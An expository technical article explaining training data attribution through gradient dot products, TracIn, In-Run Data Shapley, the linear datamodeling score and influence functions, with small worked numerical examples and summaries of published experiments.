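# Measuring a training example's contribution by gradient dot products, and how this relates to influence functions and TracIn

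## Loss gradients and the question of what one example contributes

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. Engineers use it to find mislabelled data and to decide what a training set should contain. The exact way to measure one example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which takes a full training run for each example. Much of the field therefore works with gradients, which take far less compute. Its simplest tool is the dot product, which multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.

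### One step on one example

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which we write as a single list θ. The number of parameters can range from one in a toy model to hundreds of billions in a large language model. The loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. For a language model, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, so more probable text has a lower loss. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over the training set.

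The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Call the gradient of the loss on training example n the example gradient, g_n. The gradient of the average training loss is simply the average of the example gradients, as Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of university lecture notes, points out. Gradient descent moves the parameters a little way against the gradient. For a step on example n alone:

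θ_new = θ − η g_n

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Real training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples at each step.

Now take some other loss, L, with gradient G at the current parameters. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight slope close to where the model stands, so that a small move Δ changes it by about G·Δ. Putting in the move −η g_n gives

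L(θ) − L(θ − η g_n) ≈ η G·g_n

The fall in L is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, G·g_n. This dot product is the contribution of example n at that moment of training. It is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when a step on example n increases L. The contribution also depends on the size of the gradients, so an example with a very large gradient can have a large contribution even if the two gradients are far from parallel.

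A model with one parameter is enough to check this. Let the model predict θx, with a loss of half the squared error, and start at θ = 1. The training example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 3. The model predicts 1, so the example gradient is −2. The loss L is measured on a different case, with x = 2 and a correct answer of 5. The model predicts 2 for this case, so L is 4.5 and its gradient G is −6. The contribution is (−6)(−2) = 12.

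With a learning rate of 0.01, the step takes θ to 1.02. The expansion predicts that L will fall by 0.12, and it actually falls by 0.1192. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted fall is 1.2 and the actual fall is 1.12. At a learning rate of 1, the predicted fall is 12, which is more than the whole loss, and the actual fall is 4. If the training example's correct answer had been 0 instead of 3, its gradient would have been +1 and its contribution −6, and the step would have raised L.

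### The loss whose fall matters

L can be any loss that someone wants to reduce. In *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) call it the desired loss and define it as the average loss over K chosen examples, which need not follow the same distribution as the training data. With K = 1, it is the loss on a single query, the example whose loss someone wants to explain. It can also be the loss on a validation set, which is held back from training to check how well the model generalises, or on examples from a target domain. For example, a hospital might train a model on general web text but care only about its performance on clinical notes.

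The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a training example's contribution to the average validation loss is the mean of its contributions to the losses on individual validation examples. A training example can therefore have a small positive score even if it helps a lot on some validation examples and hurts on others.

The training loss is usually a poor choice of desired loss. A model can keep lowering it by memorising, and the training text a hospital could get may differ from the text it wants the model to handle. If G were the gradient of the average training loss, the average contribution over the training set would be G·G, which is a sum of squares and so never negative. With a separate desired loss, the average contribution is the dot product of G with the average training gradient, which can be negative. When it is, a small step on the entire training set makes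 the desired loss worse, which is overfitting.

### Curvature and convergence

The Taylor prediction went wrong at large learning rates because the slope changes as the parameters move. Curvature is the rate of that change. The second-order correction is half the curvature times the squared move. In the example above, the second derivative of L is 4, so the correction is ½ × 4 × 0.02² = 0.0008, exactly the gap between 0.12 and 0.1192.

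With many parameters, curvature needs a matrix, the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the slope along parameter i as parameter j moves. From here on H means the Hessian of the average training loss. Suppose that loss depends on two parameters, a and b:

J(a, b) = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

The surface is a long, narrow valley, steep along a and almost flat along b. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1. These are its eigenvalues, the curvatures along the Hessian's own perpendicular axes, which in general don't line up with individual parameters. Subtracting a from J tilts the surface slightly and moves the lowest point to a = 0.1. Subtracting b instead moves it to b = 10, a hundred times as far. The same push moves the optimum by one over the eigenvalue, so it moves much further in flat directions than in steep ones, and a plain dot product doesn't include this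 scaling.

The signs of the eigenvalues also describe the surface's shape around a point where the gradient is zero. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the surface is shaped like a bowl. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle, like a mountain pass. A zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which the surface is flat to second order.

The loss surfaces of real networks look more like the valley than like a round bowl. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a pattern that recurs across architectures, in which most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are isolated outliers. In classifiers, the number of outliers roughly tracks the number of classes. The Hessian is too large to write out, since its number of entries is the square of the parameter count. But multiplying it by a vector needs only two gradients, taken slightly forward and slightly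 back along that vector. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used this method to estimate the spectra of language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

Training has converged when the gradient of the training objective is approximately zero, but the gradients of individual examples can still be nonzero because they cancel in the average. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the training targets are 1 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, where the example gradients are +1 and −1. Deleting either example would move the optimum by 1. A network with enough parameters can sometimes fit every example at once, and then the individual gradients all shrink towards zero.

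In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note that practitioners commonly settle for parameters that only roughly minimise the training loss, because the exact optimum is hard to reach and reaching it may cause overfitting.

### Two meanings of "contribution"

An example's contribution to a model can mean either how much the loss of interest changed at the training steps that used the example, or how the finished model would differ if the example had never been in the training set. TracIn, presented in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), estimates the first by summing the learning rate times the gradient dot product over those steps. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the second without retraining the model.

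Two identical training examples can account for different amounts of the fall in a query's loss, depending on their order. Suppose a fact appears twice in the training set, as examples A and B, and one parameter θ stores it. The parameter starts at 0, and the loss on either copy is ½(θ − 1)². The query is the same fact with the same loss, so its loss starts at 0.5. Training alternates between A and B, starting with A, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 1, which cuts the query's loss to a quarter of its previous value. The first step on A lowers the loss by 0.375, the first on B by about 0.094, and the next on A by about 0.023. Over a long run, the loss falls by 0.5 in total, with 0.4 from the steps on A and 0.1 from the steps on B.

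If we delete A and retrain, B alone takes θ to 1, and the query's loss still ends at zero. The same happens if we delete B instead. By the counterfactual measure, each copy therefore contributed nothing, although deleting both leaves the loss at 0.5. The historical measure is also odd, since A scores four times as much as B only because it comes first. With a very small learning rate, each copy's score approaches 0.25.

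Garima and colleagues call drop-and-retrain the inferior counterfactual partly because training data can contain copies and near copies of an example. Their view seems right for anyone who wants to credit the data behind an ability, but wrong for a company that must delete one document and wants to know what the model will lose, because the correct answer is zero if copies remain.

The problem also arises without exact duplicates. In a toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), removing any one point from a cluster of several did not move the classifier's decision boundary, and only a point alone in its cluster had a non-zero effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same result for an idealised model in which one point is enough to cover its whole group. When every group has two or more points, removing any single point changes nothing, so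 the measure cannot rank the data.

### Two measuring sticks

The leave-one-out effect puts a number on the counterfactual:

leave-one-out effect of n = (desired loss after training without n) − (desired loss after training on everything)

A positive value means that the model is worse off without the example. All scores here use the same sign convention, so a positive score means that training on the example lowers the desired loss. Some papers use the opposite sign, and their formulas are converted here to match.

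Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea of removing an example and retraining to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on "case deletion diagnostics" for regression. This is impractical for neural networks because scoring n examples takes n + 1 training runs, and because the results are noisy. The starting parameters and the order of the data differ from run to run, so two models trained on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example. Averaging over runs reduces the noise, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. In an experiment with a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predicted and measured leave-one-out results were almost uncorrelated on individual runs. The effect of deleting an example was visible only in means over a very large number of runs, which differed slightly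 from one deleted example to another, and the method under test detected these differences.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes the more basic objection that leave-one-out should not be a gold standard at all, because a training example's effect depends on the state of the model when it trains on that example. A and B above illustrate this on a small scale.

Most recent work relies on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and train a model on each. For a given query, the attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over many queries. With the sign convention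 above, a higher sum should go with a lower loss, so the output to compare is minus the loss. A score of 1 means the method orders the subsets perfectly. Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same score as one that gets the sizes right.

Because each subset leaves out many examples at once, the LDS can detect effects that leave-one-out misses. When the subsets are random halves of the data, about a quarter of them contain neither A nor B, and a method that scored both copies zero could not predict the resulting rise in loss. Adding scores is still a crude model of the two copies' joint effect, because either copy alone removes the whole loss of 0.5 and the second removes nothing more, which no pair of fixed scores can reproduce. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that summing individual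 scores can discard joint effects.

The LDS is also noisy, and the noise biases it downwards. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) divided the variance between retrainings on the same subset by the variance between subsets. The typical ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for the text model BERT on the QNLI dataset. By their formula, which uses ordinary rather than rank correlation, a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.77 on the image task with the customary five retrainings per subset, and about 0.96 on GPT-2. Raw scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare. Using few subsets also biases the score; after correcting for this, Vary and colleagues got the accuracy of 96 subsets from 32.

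Both measures test counterfactual predictions about retraining. A low LDS for TracIn shows that its scores predict the results of retraining badly, but not whether they correctly describe what happened during the original run.

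## The dot product as a record of what happened in training

For a single training step, the historical and counterfactual measures agree. A step on example n lowers the desired loss by about η G·g_n, and skipping the step leaves the loss unchanged, so the same quantity measures both the effect of the step and the effect of omitting it. The two measures differ later in the run, when other examples make up for the missing step. For example, if A and B contain the same fact, training on B makes up for skipping A. To extend the historical measure to a whole run, we need to add up the loss reductions from every step and divide each one among the examples in its batch.

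### Length, angle and projection

With many parameters, the second-order correction uses the Hessian of L, written H_L:

L(θ) − L(θ − η g_n) ≈ η G·g_n − ½ η² g_n·H_L g_n

Halving the learning rate halves the first term and quarters the second. So if G·g_n is not zero, its sign gives the right direction of change once the step is small enough.

The dot product can also be written in terms of lengths and an angle:

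G·g_n = |G| |g_n| cos φ

The bars denote the length of a gradient, and φ is the angle between g_n and G. At any given moment |G| is the same for every training example, so the ranking of examples depends only on |g_n| cos φ. This is the projection of g_n on the direction of G, which gives the part of the step along the direction of steepest descent for the desired loss. The part at right angles to G has no first-order effect on that loss.

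Suppose G = (3, 4). An example whose gradient is (6, 8), in the same direction as G, contributes 50. A gradient of (40, −30) is five times as long but contributes nothing because it is at right angles to G. A gradient of (30, 0) has a cosine of only 0.6 with G, yet it contributes 90 because it is three times as long as the first.

Training examples with long gradients can dominate a ranking by dot product. Garima and colleagues saw this with a classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. Training examples that the model got wrong had high losses and long gradients, so they ranked as strong influences on many different queries, and the team filtered them out to get a clearer pattern. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients removes the problem, but the result is a cosine, which no longer estimates a change in loss.

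### The rate at which the desired loss falls

Gu and colleagues study how to weight training data so that a language model learns as fast as possible. They name G·g_n the contribution of example n and write it CT_n(t), where t is the time since training began. To make the mathematics easier, they replace separate steps with a continuous motion called gradient flow. Each example has a weight γ_n(t), the weights sum to 1, and the parameters move as

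dθ/dt = −Σ γ_n(t) g_n

By the chain rule, the desired loss changes at the rate G·dθ/dt. Substituting the motion above gives

−dL/dt = Σ γ_n(t) G·g_n = Σ γ_n(t) CT_n(t)

The speed at which the desired loss falls is thus the weighted average of the contributions. In ordinary training every weight is 1/N, for N examples, and the average is a plain one. If a training set has two examples with contributions of 30 and −10, the loss falls at a rate of 10. Moving three quarters of the weight to the helpful example raises the rate to 20, at least until the gradients change. (Gu and colleagues prove that under an optimal weighting all examples with non-zero weight contribute equally.)

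A contribution can be described as a local learning speed, since it projects the descent on one example onto the desired direction. It generally drops as training goes on, because the example's gradient gets shorter as the model fits the example, and the gradient's direction can drift away from G if the training data differ from the data that matter.

The identity is exact only for continuous gradient flow. Gradient descent approximates this flow in short, straight steps, so the sum of contributions leaves out the effect of the loss's curvature within each step.

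### TracIn

Garima and colleagues begin with a score that has no such error. Assume for now that each training step uses one example, and let θ_t be the parameters before step t. The idealised TracIn score of example n for a query with loss L is

ideal score of n = Σ [L(θ_t) − L(θ_{t+1})], over the steps t that used n

Each step belongs to exactly one example, so adding up the scores of all the examples adds up the loss changes of all the steps. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

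sum of all ideal scores = L(θ_0) − L(θ_T)

where θ_T is the finished model. Garima and colleagues prove this as a lemma and compare it to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between two values of a function from its slope along the path between them.

This lemma is the best argument for the historical view. The scores are in units of loss and have a fixed total. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss surface, the choice of optimiser or whether training has converged. Leave-one-out effects have no fixed total, and for the duplicated fact they add up to zero.

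The drawback is that someone has to choose the query before training and measure its loss at every step. TracIn proper replaces each loss change with its first-order estimate:

TracIn(n) = Σ η_t G·g_n, over the steps t that used n

with both gradients taken at θ_t. Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

The scores now add up only approximately to the drop in loss. With the learning rate of 0.5 in the duplicated-fact example, the first-order scores are 0.533 for A and 0.133 for B. They sum to 0.667, but the loss fell by 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sum is 0.5025.

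When a step averages the gradients of b examples, the first-order estimate splits into one term per example, (η_t/b) G·g_n, because the batch gradient is itself a sum. But Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to split the exact loss change, so they left the idealised score undefined for minibatches.

### Working from checkpoints

Even the first-order score needs the parameters at every step, which would mean replaying the entire run for each new query. Garima and colleagues therefore use a few checkpoints, which engineers usually save anyway:

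TracInCP(n) = Σ η_i G·g_n, over the checkpoints i

Here both gradients are taken at checkpoint i, and η_i is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. The derivation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant within each stretch. It also approximates the parameters at each visit by those at the next checkpoint. The one-visit assumption matters only for the total, and the TracIn paper describes the score as useful without it.

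Using gradients from the next checkpoint can greatly underestimate contributions when the loss falls quickly. Suppose we save a checkpoint after each pass through A and B. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first pass removes most of the loss before the first checkpoint, so A and B score only 0.033 each. At a learning rate of 0.01, they score 0.244 each, and the total of 0.488 is close to the true 0.5.

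A and B now score the same, because identical examples have identical gradients at any checkpoint. Garima and colleagues point out that ignoring the order of the data is in a sense an improvement, since another run would use a different order. But the score is then less of a record of what happened in training, because it estimates what training on the example at each checkpoint would have done. It can even be computed for an example that was never in the training set.

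Practitioners often use only the gradients of the network's last layer to save memory and time. They can also multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. The dot products of these shorter vectors match those of the full gradients on average. If practitioners store the shorter vectors for the whole training set, they can find the proponents of a new query with a nearest-neighbour search.

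### What the TracIn experiments tested

The most direct test of the approximations used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, Garima and colleagues compared the loss change predicted by the dot products at each training step with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence for the one-step formula, although the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were doubled. The test also measured the effect of a whole minibatch, so it doesn't check how the credit was divided among its examples.

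On the same network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of the run agreed better with TracIn computed at every step than scores from the final checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling fast. By the end of training the loss has flattened and the gradients are small, so the last checkpoint carries little information about how the model reached that point.

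In the best-known experiment, Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network on correct labels. For 10% of the training images, they then replaced the label with the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability, and trained a new network on the altered data. The new network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

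They then ranked the training images by self-influence, which is the TracIn score of an example for its own loss. The idea is that a mislabelled image is an outlier, so the model can learn its label only from the image itself. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. The first 20% contained under 50% of them when the ranking used influence functions or representer points, a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by either of the other methods.

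All three methods used only the last layer. For influence functions, this was because the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how influence functions would have performed on the full network. On MNIST, the team did apply influence functions to all the parameters, and TracIn again found more of the errors. But the procedure for estimating the inverse Hessian sometimes failed to converge, and its scores were noisy.

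A larger limitation is that self-influence doesn't test the direction of a gradient. The dot product is between a gradient and itself, so the cosine is always 1 and the score is a sum of η |g_n|². The experiment shows that mislabelled images have large gradients during training, but not whether the dot product of two different examples' gradients identifies the right training data for a query.

The choice of checkpoints probably explains part of TracIn's lead. The finished network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, so their gradients would have been small by then. TracIn used every 30th checkpoint of a run of 270 passes through the data, including some from before the network had fitted those labels. It also found different errors at different checkpoints, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th. The learning rates mattered less, since weighting all checkpoints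 equally gave similar results.

When the training and test examples are different, the paper's evidence comes mostly from inspecting the results. Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to a network trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, using three checkpoints and the last layer. Most of the proponents had the same label as the query image. The opponents were often plausible sources of confusion, such as castles for a church and French bulldogs for a Boston bull terrier, but the opponents of a chameleon included broccoli and jackfruit. Garima and colleagues say they did not intend these applications as an evaluation.

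### Dividing a minibatch

The exact loss change from a minibatch is hard to divide among its examples because they interact. Suppose A and B, the two copies of the same fact, fall into the same batch at θ = 0, and each pushes θ up by 0.5. Together they take θ to 1 and lower the loss by 0.5. Either copy alone would have lowered it by 0.375, so whichever we add second lowers it by only another 0.125.

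The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is cooperative game theory's standard answer to this kind of problem. Members join one at a time, and each is credited with what it adds when it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. In this example, each copy gets the average of 0.375 and 0.125, which is 0.25, and the two shares add up to 0.5.

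Earlier work on valuing data applied the Shapley value to complete training runs, which meant retraining the model on many subsets of the data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply it to one step at a time. For a subset S of the batch at step t, they ask how much the query's loss would have fallen if only the members of S had moved the parameters:

v_t(S) = L(θ_t) − L(θ_t − η_t Σ g_j), summing over the examples j in S

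Here η_t includes the division by the batch size. In-Run Data Shapley computes each example's Shapley value at every step and adds the values up over the run.

Its link to the dot product takes two lines. To first order,

v_t(S) ≈ η_t Σ G·g_j, summing over the examples j in S

Adding example n to any subset adds η_t G·g_n to this sum, so n's average credit over all orders is also η_t G·g_n. Summing this credit over the steps that used n gives the first-order TracIn score for minibatches. Wang and colleagues match this score to "TracIN-Ideal", but Garima and colleagues use that name for the exact loss change, which the score only approximates.

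The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions. An example that never changes the outcome gets zero, examples with the same effect get equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. The fourth condition is that shares can be added across separate games, so Wang and colleagues can sum them over steps and queries. The rule that Garima and colleagues lacked therefore exists, and to first order it gives the same split they had adopted for convenience.

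Keeping the second-order term brings back the interactions. For example n at one step, the score becomes

η G·g_n − ½ η² g_n·H_L Σ g_j, summing over the whole batch

This formula takes the joint effect that each pair of examples has through the curvature of the query's loss and splits it equally between them. For A and B in the same batch, the first-order score is 0.5 each, twice the true share. The correction subtracts 0.25 from each score, leaving exactly 0.25. It therefore makes near copies within a batch share the credit, which the plain dot product does not do.

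This doesn't help if A and B fall into different batches. Each step divides only its own loss change, so the copy that comes first still gets more. Wang and colleagues describe the sum of all the v_t as the loss change over a run that used only the subset S. That is too strong, because every term starts from the parameters θ_t of the original run, and a model trained only on S would have different parameters after the first step.

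The four conditions also don't determine what to divide. They give a unique division once that has been chosen, and the Shapley value of complete retraining runs satisfies them equally well. Wang and colleagues prefer their version for judging a particular model, because retraining scores describe the average behaviour of a training procedure and vary with the random seed. They concede that retraining is better for questions about the procedure itself and also works for models that don't learn in steps.

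### Scoring every step at almost no cost

Garima and colleagues turned to checkpoints because scoring every step seemed impractical. Wang and colleagues found a way to do it during ordinary training. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is a table of products. Each entry multiplies one number from the layer's input, a, by one number from b, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For two examples, the dot product of these tables simplifies to

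(a_1·a_2)(b_1·b_2)

Training already computes a and b, so there is no need to build any single example's full gradient. Garima and colleagues used the same identity earlier for fully connected layers. Wang and colleagues add the query to the training batch, compute its dot product with every other example in the batch during a single backward pass, and leave the query out of the parameter update. They call this the ghost dot-product.

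The published version of the paper (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) reports training speeds for the language model GPT-2 Small on one graphics processor. Training processed 76.2 examples per second without scoring, 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores, which need another backward pass. Computing each example's gradient separately cut the two scoring speeds to 4.2 and 1.8, respectively.

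The drawback is that the query must be available before training starts, as with idealised TracIn. For queries that come up later, Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints, though they say it is unclear which ones to pick.

Their tests suggest that the one-step approximation still holds for a model about 500 times the size of the MNIST network. In the 2024 version, the average first-order error for GPT-2 was under 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and under 10% at 0.0001. The second-order errors were under 2% and under 4%, respectively. These figures exclude the 20% of cases that were outliers, many of which had a true change close to zero. In theory, the error should shrink as the learning rate falls, and they attribute the larger errors at the lower rate to dividing by very small numbers. In the published version, the rank correlation between first-order predictions and true one-step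 changes was above 0.94.

In the real run, however, the team trained with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. They scored the data as if the steps were plain gradient descent, so the scores may not add up to the actual loss reduction. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) aims to extend the method to Adam.

### What the scores found in a language model's training data

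The most practical result is a way to clean training data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already filtered. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores for the Pile's validation set. Some of these were just unlike the validation data, but many were of low quality. When the team removed every text with a negative score and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

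This result shows that a historical measure can be useful for a counterfactual purpose, because removing examples based on scores from one run improved another. Removing many examples together also avoids the problem with removing a single duplicate. The time saved doesn't account for the run that produced the scores, so filtering saves time overall only if someone trains on the cleaned data again. Filtering by influence functions sped up training almost as much, even though it used only the last layer of the finished model.

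Because the scores are computed at each step, they also show when each kind of text helped. For a passage of mathematics, scientific papers from the arXiv repository accounted for a much larger share of the total value than of the data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, then hurt, and finally had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches the basics of language early on and that specialised text matters more afterwards. A score based only on the finished model could not show this change. Scores of all kinds shrank as training progressed, so a text's total depends partly on when it happened to appear.

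In a third experiment, they had GPT-4 rewrite texts from the training set, used the rewrites as queries, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. For a close paraphrase, the original ranked first. For a heavy paraphrase, its average rank was 32 with either order of In-Run Data Shapley and 39 with influence functions. For a new text on a similar topic, its average rank was 146 with first-order In-Run Data Shapley and 292 with influence functions. BM25, a standard search formula that compares words, did better on the heavy paraphrase, with an average rank of 1.6, but much worse on the similar topic, with about 20,900.

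The dot product evidently picks up more than shared wording. Wang and colleagues argue that some owners of training data should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks alone don't support that, because they don't show how large each contribution is. A text can rank 146th out of 320,000 and still account for only a tiny part of the fall in loss.

Gradients had no general advantage over word matching either. The 2024 version compares the share of the 1,000 top-scoring texts that came from the query's source with that source's share of the Pile. For computer code, the ratio was 30.5 for first-order gradient scores and 18.8 for BM25, a word-matching method. For legal documents, it was only 14.6 for the gradient scores and 72.6 for BM25.

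### A single checkpoint

If we keep only one checkpoint, TracIn becomes a single dot product between two examples' gradients, usually in the finished model. Comparing examples through the gradients of one trained network is slightly older than TracIn. It appears in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which *Neural Random Projection* (2020) dates to 2019.

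Charpiat and colleagues ask how far a change in the parameters that alters the network's output for one input would also alter its output for another. Let f(x) be the output of a network with a single output, and ∇f(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. The smallest change in the parameters that raises f(x) by a small amount ε points along ∇f(x). It changes the output for another input x′ by

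ε ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) / |∇f(x)|²

If a small update that changes the network's output for one input by ε also changes its output for another input by close to ε, the network can hardly adjust one output without adjusting the other. To get a symmetric measure, Charpiat and colleagues divide the dot product of the two gradients by the lengths of both, which gives the cosine of the angle between them.

These are gradients of the output, whereas TracIn uses gradients of the loss. The chain rule connects them. Write e for the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the output, which for half the squared error is the prediction minus the correct answer. Then for a query q and a training example n,

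G·g_n = e_q e_n ∇f(x_q)·∇f(x_n)

The contribution is the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the two errors. In the one-parameter model that predicts θx, the inputs are 1 and 2, so their similarity is 2. The errors are −2 and −3, so the contribution is 2 × (−2) × (−3) = 12, as before.

Charpiat and colleagues deliberately leave the network's errors out of their similarity measure. They trained a network in several rounds on satellite images with badly aligned building outlines, and it cut the median alignment error from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to averaging, since the network treats similar images alike and the random errors in their labels partly cancel. Once such a network has converged, its remaining errors are mostly label noise and point in random directions, so a measure built on the loss would mix that noise into the similarity.

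A measure of contribution has to include the errors, since the model learns nothing more from an example it already predicts perfectly. But this makes the finished model a poor guide to what each example contributed during training. Its dot products estimate the effect of one more step, and Garima and colleagues warn that using the final model alone can give noisy results. When training on the duplicated fact ends at θ = 1, both copies have a gradient of zero, so the dot product gives them no contribution, although they account for the entire fall in the loss.

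## Influence functions as an estimate of what would change without the example

If an example's score measures what deleting it would change, either copy of the duplicated fact should score zero. Estimating such effects without retraining is an old problem in statistics. Least-squares regression fits a line or plane by minimising squared errors, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a single outlier can move the fit by any amount. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg warned that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship.

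The mathematical idea comes from Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which takes the derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. An estimator is a rule, such as averaging, that turns data into a number. The derivative is the rate at which this number changes as one value gains a little weight. For the mean, the rate is the difference between that value and the mean, so an extreme value can have unlimited influence, whereas for the median the rate is bounded.

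Early applications were small; one study used 24 cases and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to deep learning. It uses the formula for the change in a model's parameters from *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) to estimate how each training example affects the loss on a chosen test example.

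### Deriving the formula

Let J be the average loss over N training examples and ℓ_n the loss on example n. Give example n a little extra weight, ε:

J_ε(θ) = J(θ) + ε ℓ_n(θ)

θ(ε) denotes the parameters that minimise this new objective. At ε = 0 they are the parameters of the finished model. At ε = −1/N the extra term cancels example n's share of the average, which gives the model trained without that example. This assumes that the objective has exactly one minimum (otherwise θ(ε) could mean several models) and that training has reached it.

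The gradient is zero at the minimum:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_n(θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε, which requires losses with second derivatives. With H_n for the Hessian of example n's own loss, the result is

(H + ε H_n) dθ/dε + g_n = 0

At ε = 0 the H_n term vanishes. If H has an inverse, we can solve for the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_n

Koh and Liang assume that J is strictly convex, like a single bowl, and that all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are positive. This covers both the unique minimum and the inverse. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the desired loss falls as example n gains weight:

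−dL/dε = G·H⁻¹g_n

This is the influence function. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign, because they report the rise in the loss. To estimate the effect of deleting the example, multiply by 1/N:

leave-one-out effect of n ≈ (1/N) G·H⁻¹g_n

This last step assumes that the change is small, since it extends the slope at ε = 0 in a straight line to ε = −1/N. Setting ε = +1/N instead estimates the effect of adding a new example. *CUPID* (2025), which uses influence functions to curate training data for robots, gives both versions.

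### When deletion is not a small change

Suppose one parameter θ stores a fact and the training set contains k copies of it, each with the loss ½(θ − 1)². A penalty of ½θ² pulls θ towards zero, and training minimises the total. The optimum is θ = k/(k + 1). With a single copy, θ is 0.5 and the loss on the fact is 0.125. Deleting the copy lowers θ to 0 and raises the loss to 0.5, an increase of 0.375. The influence function estimates an increase of 0.125, a third of the true value. With ten copies, deleting one raises the loss by 0.00087, and the estimate of 0.00075 is much closer.

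Part of the error with a single copy arises because H still includes the curvature of the deleted example. Statisticians have studied a better approximation since at least 1981, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). It takes a Newton step on the loss without the example, which means jumping to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of that loss. With a single copy, this lowers the curvature from 2 to 1 and raises the predicted fall in θ from 0.25 to 0.5, which is exact.

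The gap between reweighting and deleting can be much larger. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) compares two regression cases that have exactly the same effect when deleted. Cook's figures imply that extrapolating linearly from the slope at full weight to zero weight would predict 99% of the deletion's effect on the fit for one case and only 5% for the other. The fit follows the second case so closely that it hardly moves until the case has lost nearly all its weight.

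Cook saw this as a reason to study small changes of weight for their own sake. Deletion treats a case as either fully reliable or worthless, but an analyst may only suspect that it is somewhat noisier than the rest. The derivative addresses that concern better than the deletion effect does.

### What the inverse Hessian does

In the long, narrow valley described earlier, the curvature is 10 along parameter a and 0.1 along b, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.1 and the second by 10. Suppose G = (1, 1) and an example has gradient (5, −1). The dot product is 4, so a small step on the example lowers the desired loss. But the influence function is 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so giving the example more weight and training to the new optimum would raise the desired loss.

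The sign changes because of the other training examples. Moving along the steep direction quickly raises their losses, so the optimum shifts only a little that way. Moving along the flat direction barely raises their losses, so the optimum shifts a long way before the gradients balance again. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Copies of an example also add resistance. In the case with k copies, going from one copy to ten raises the total curvature from 2 to 11.

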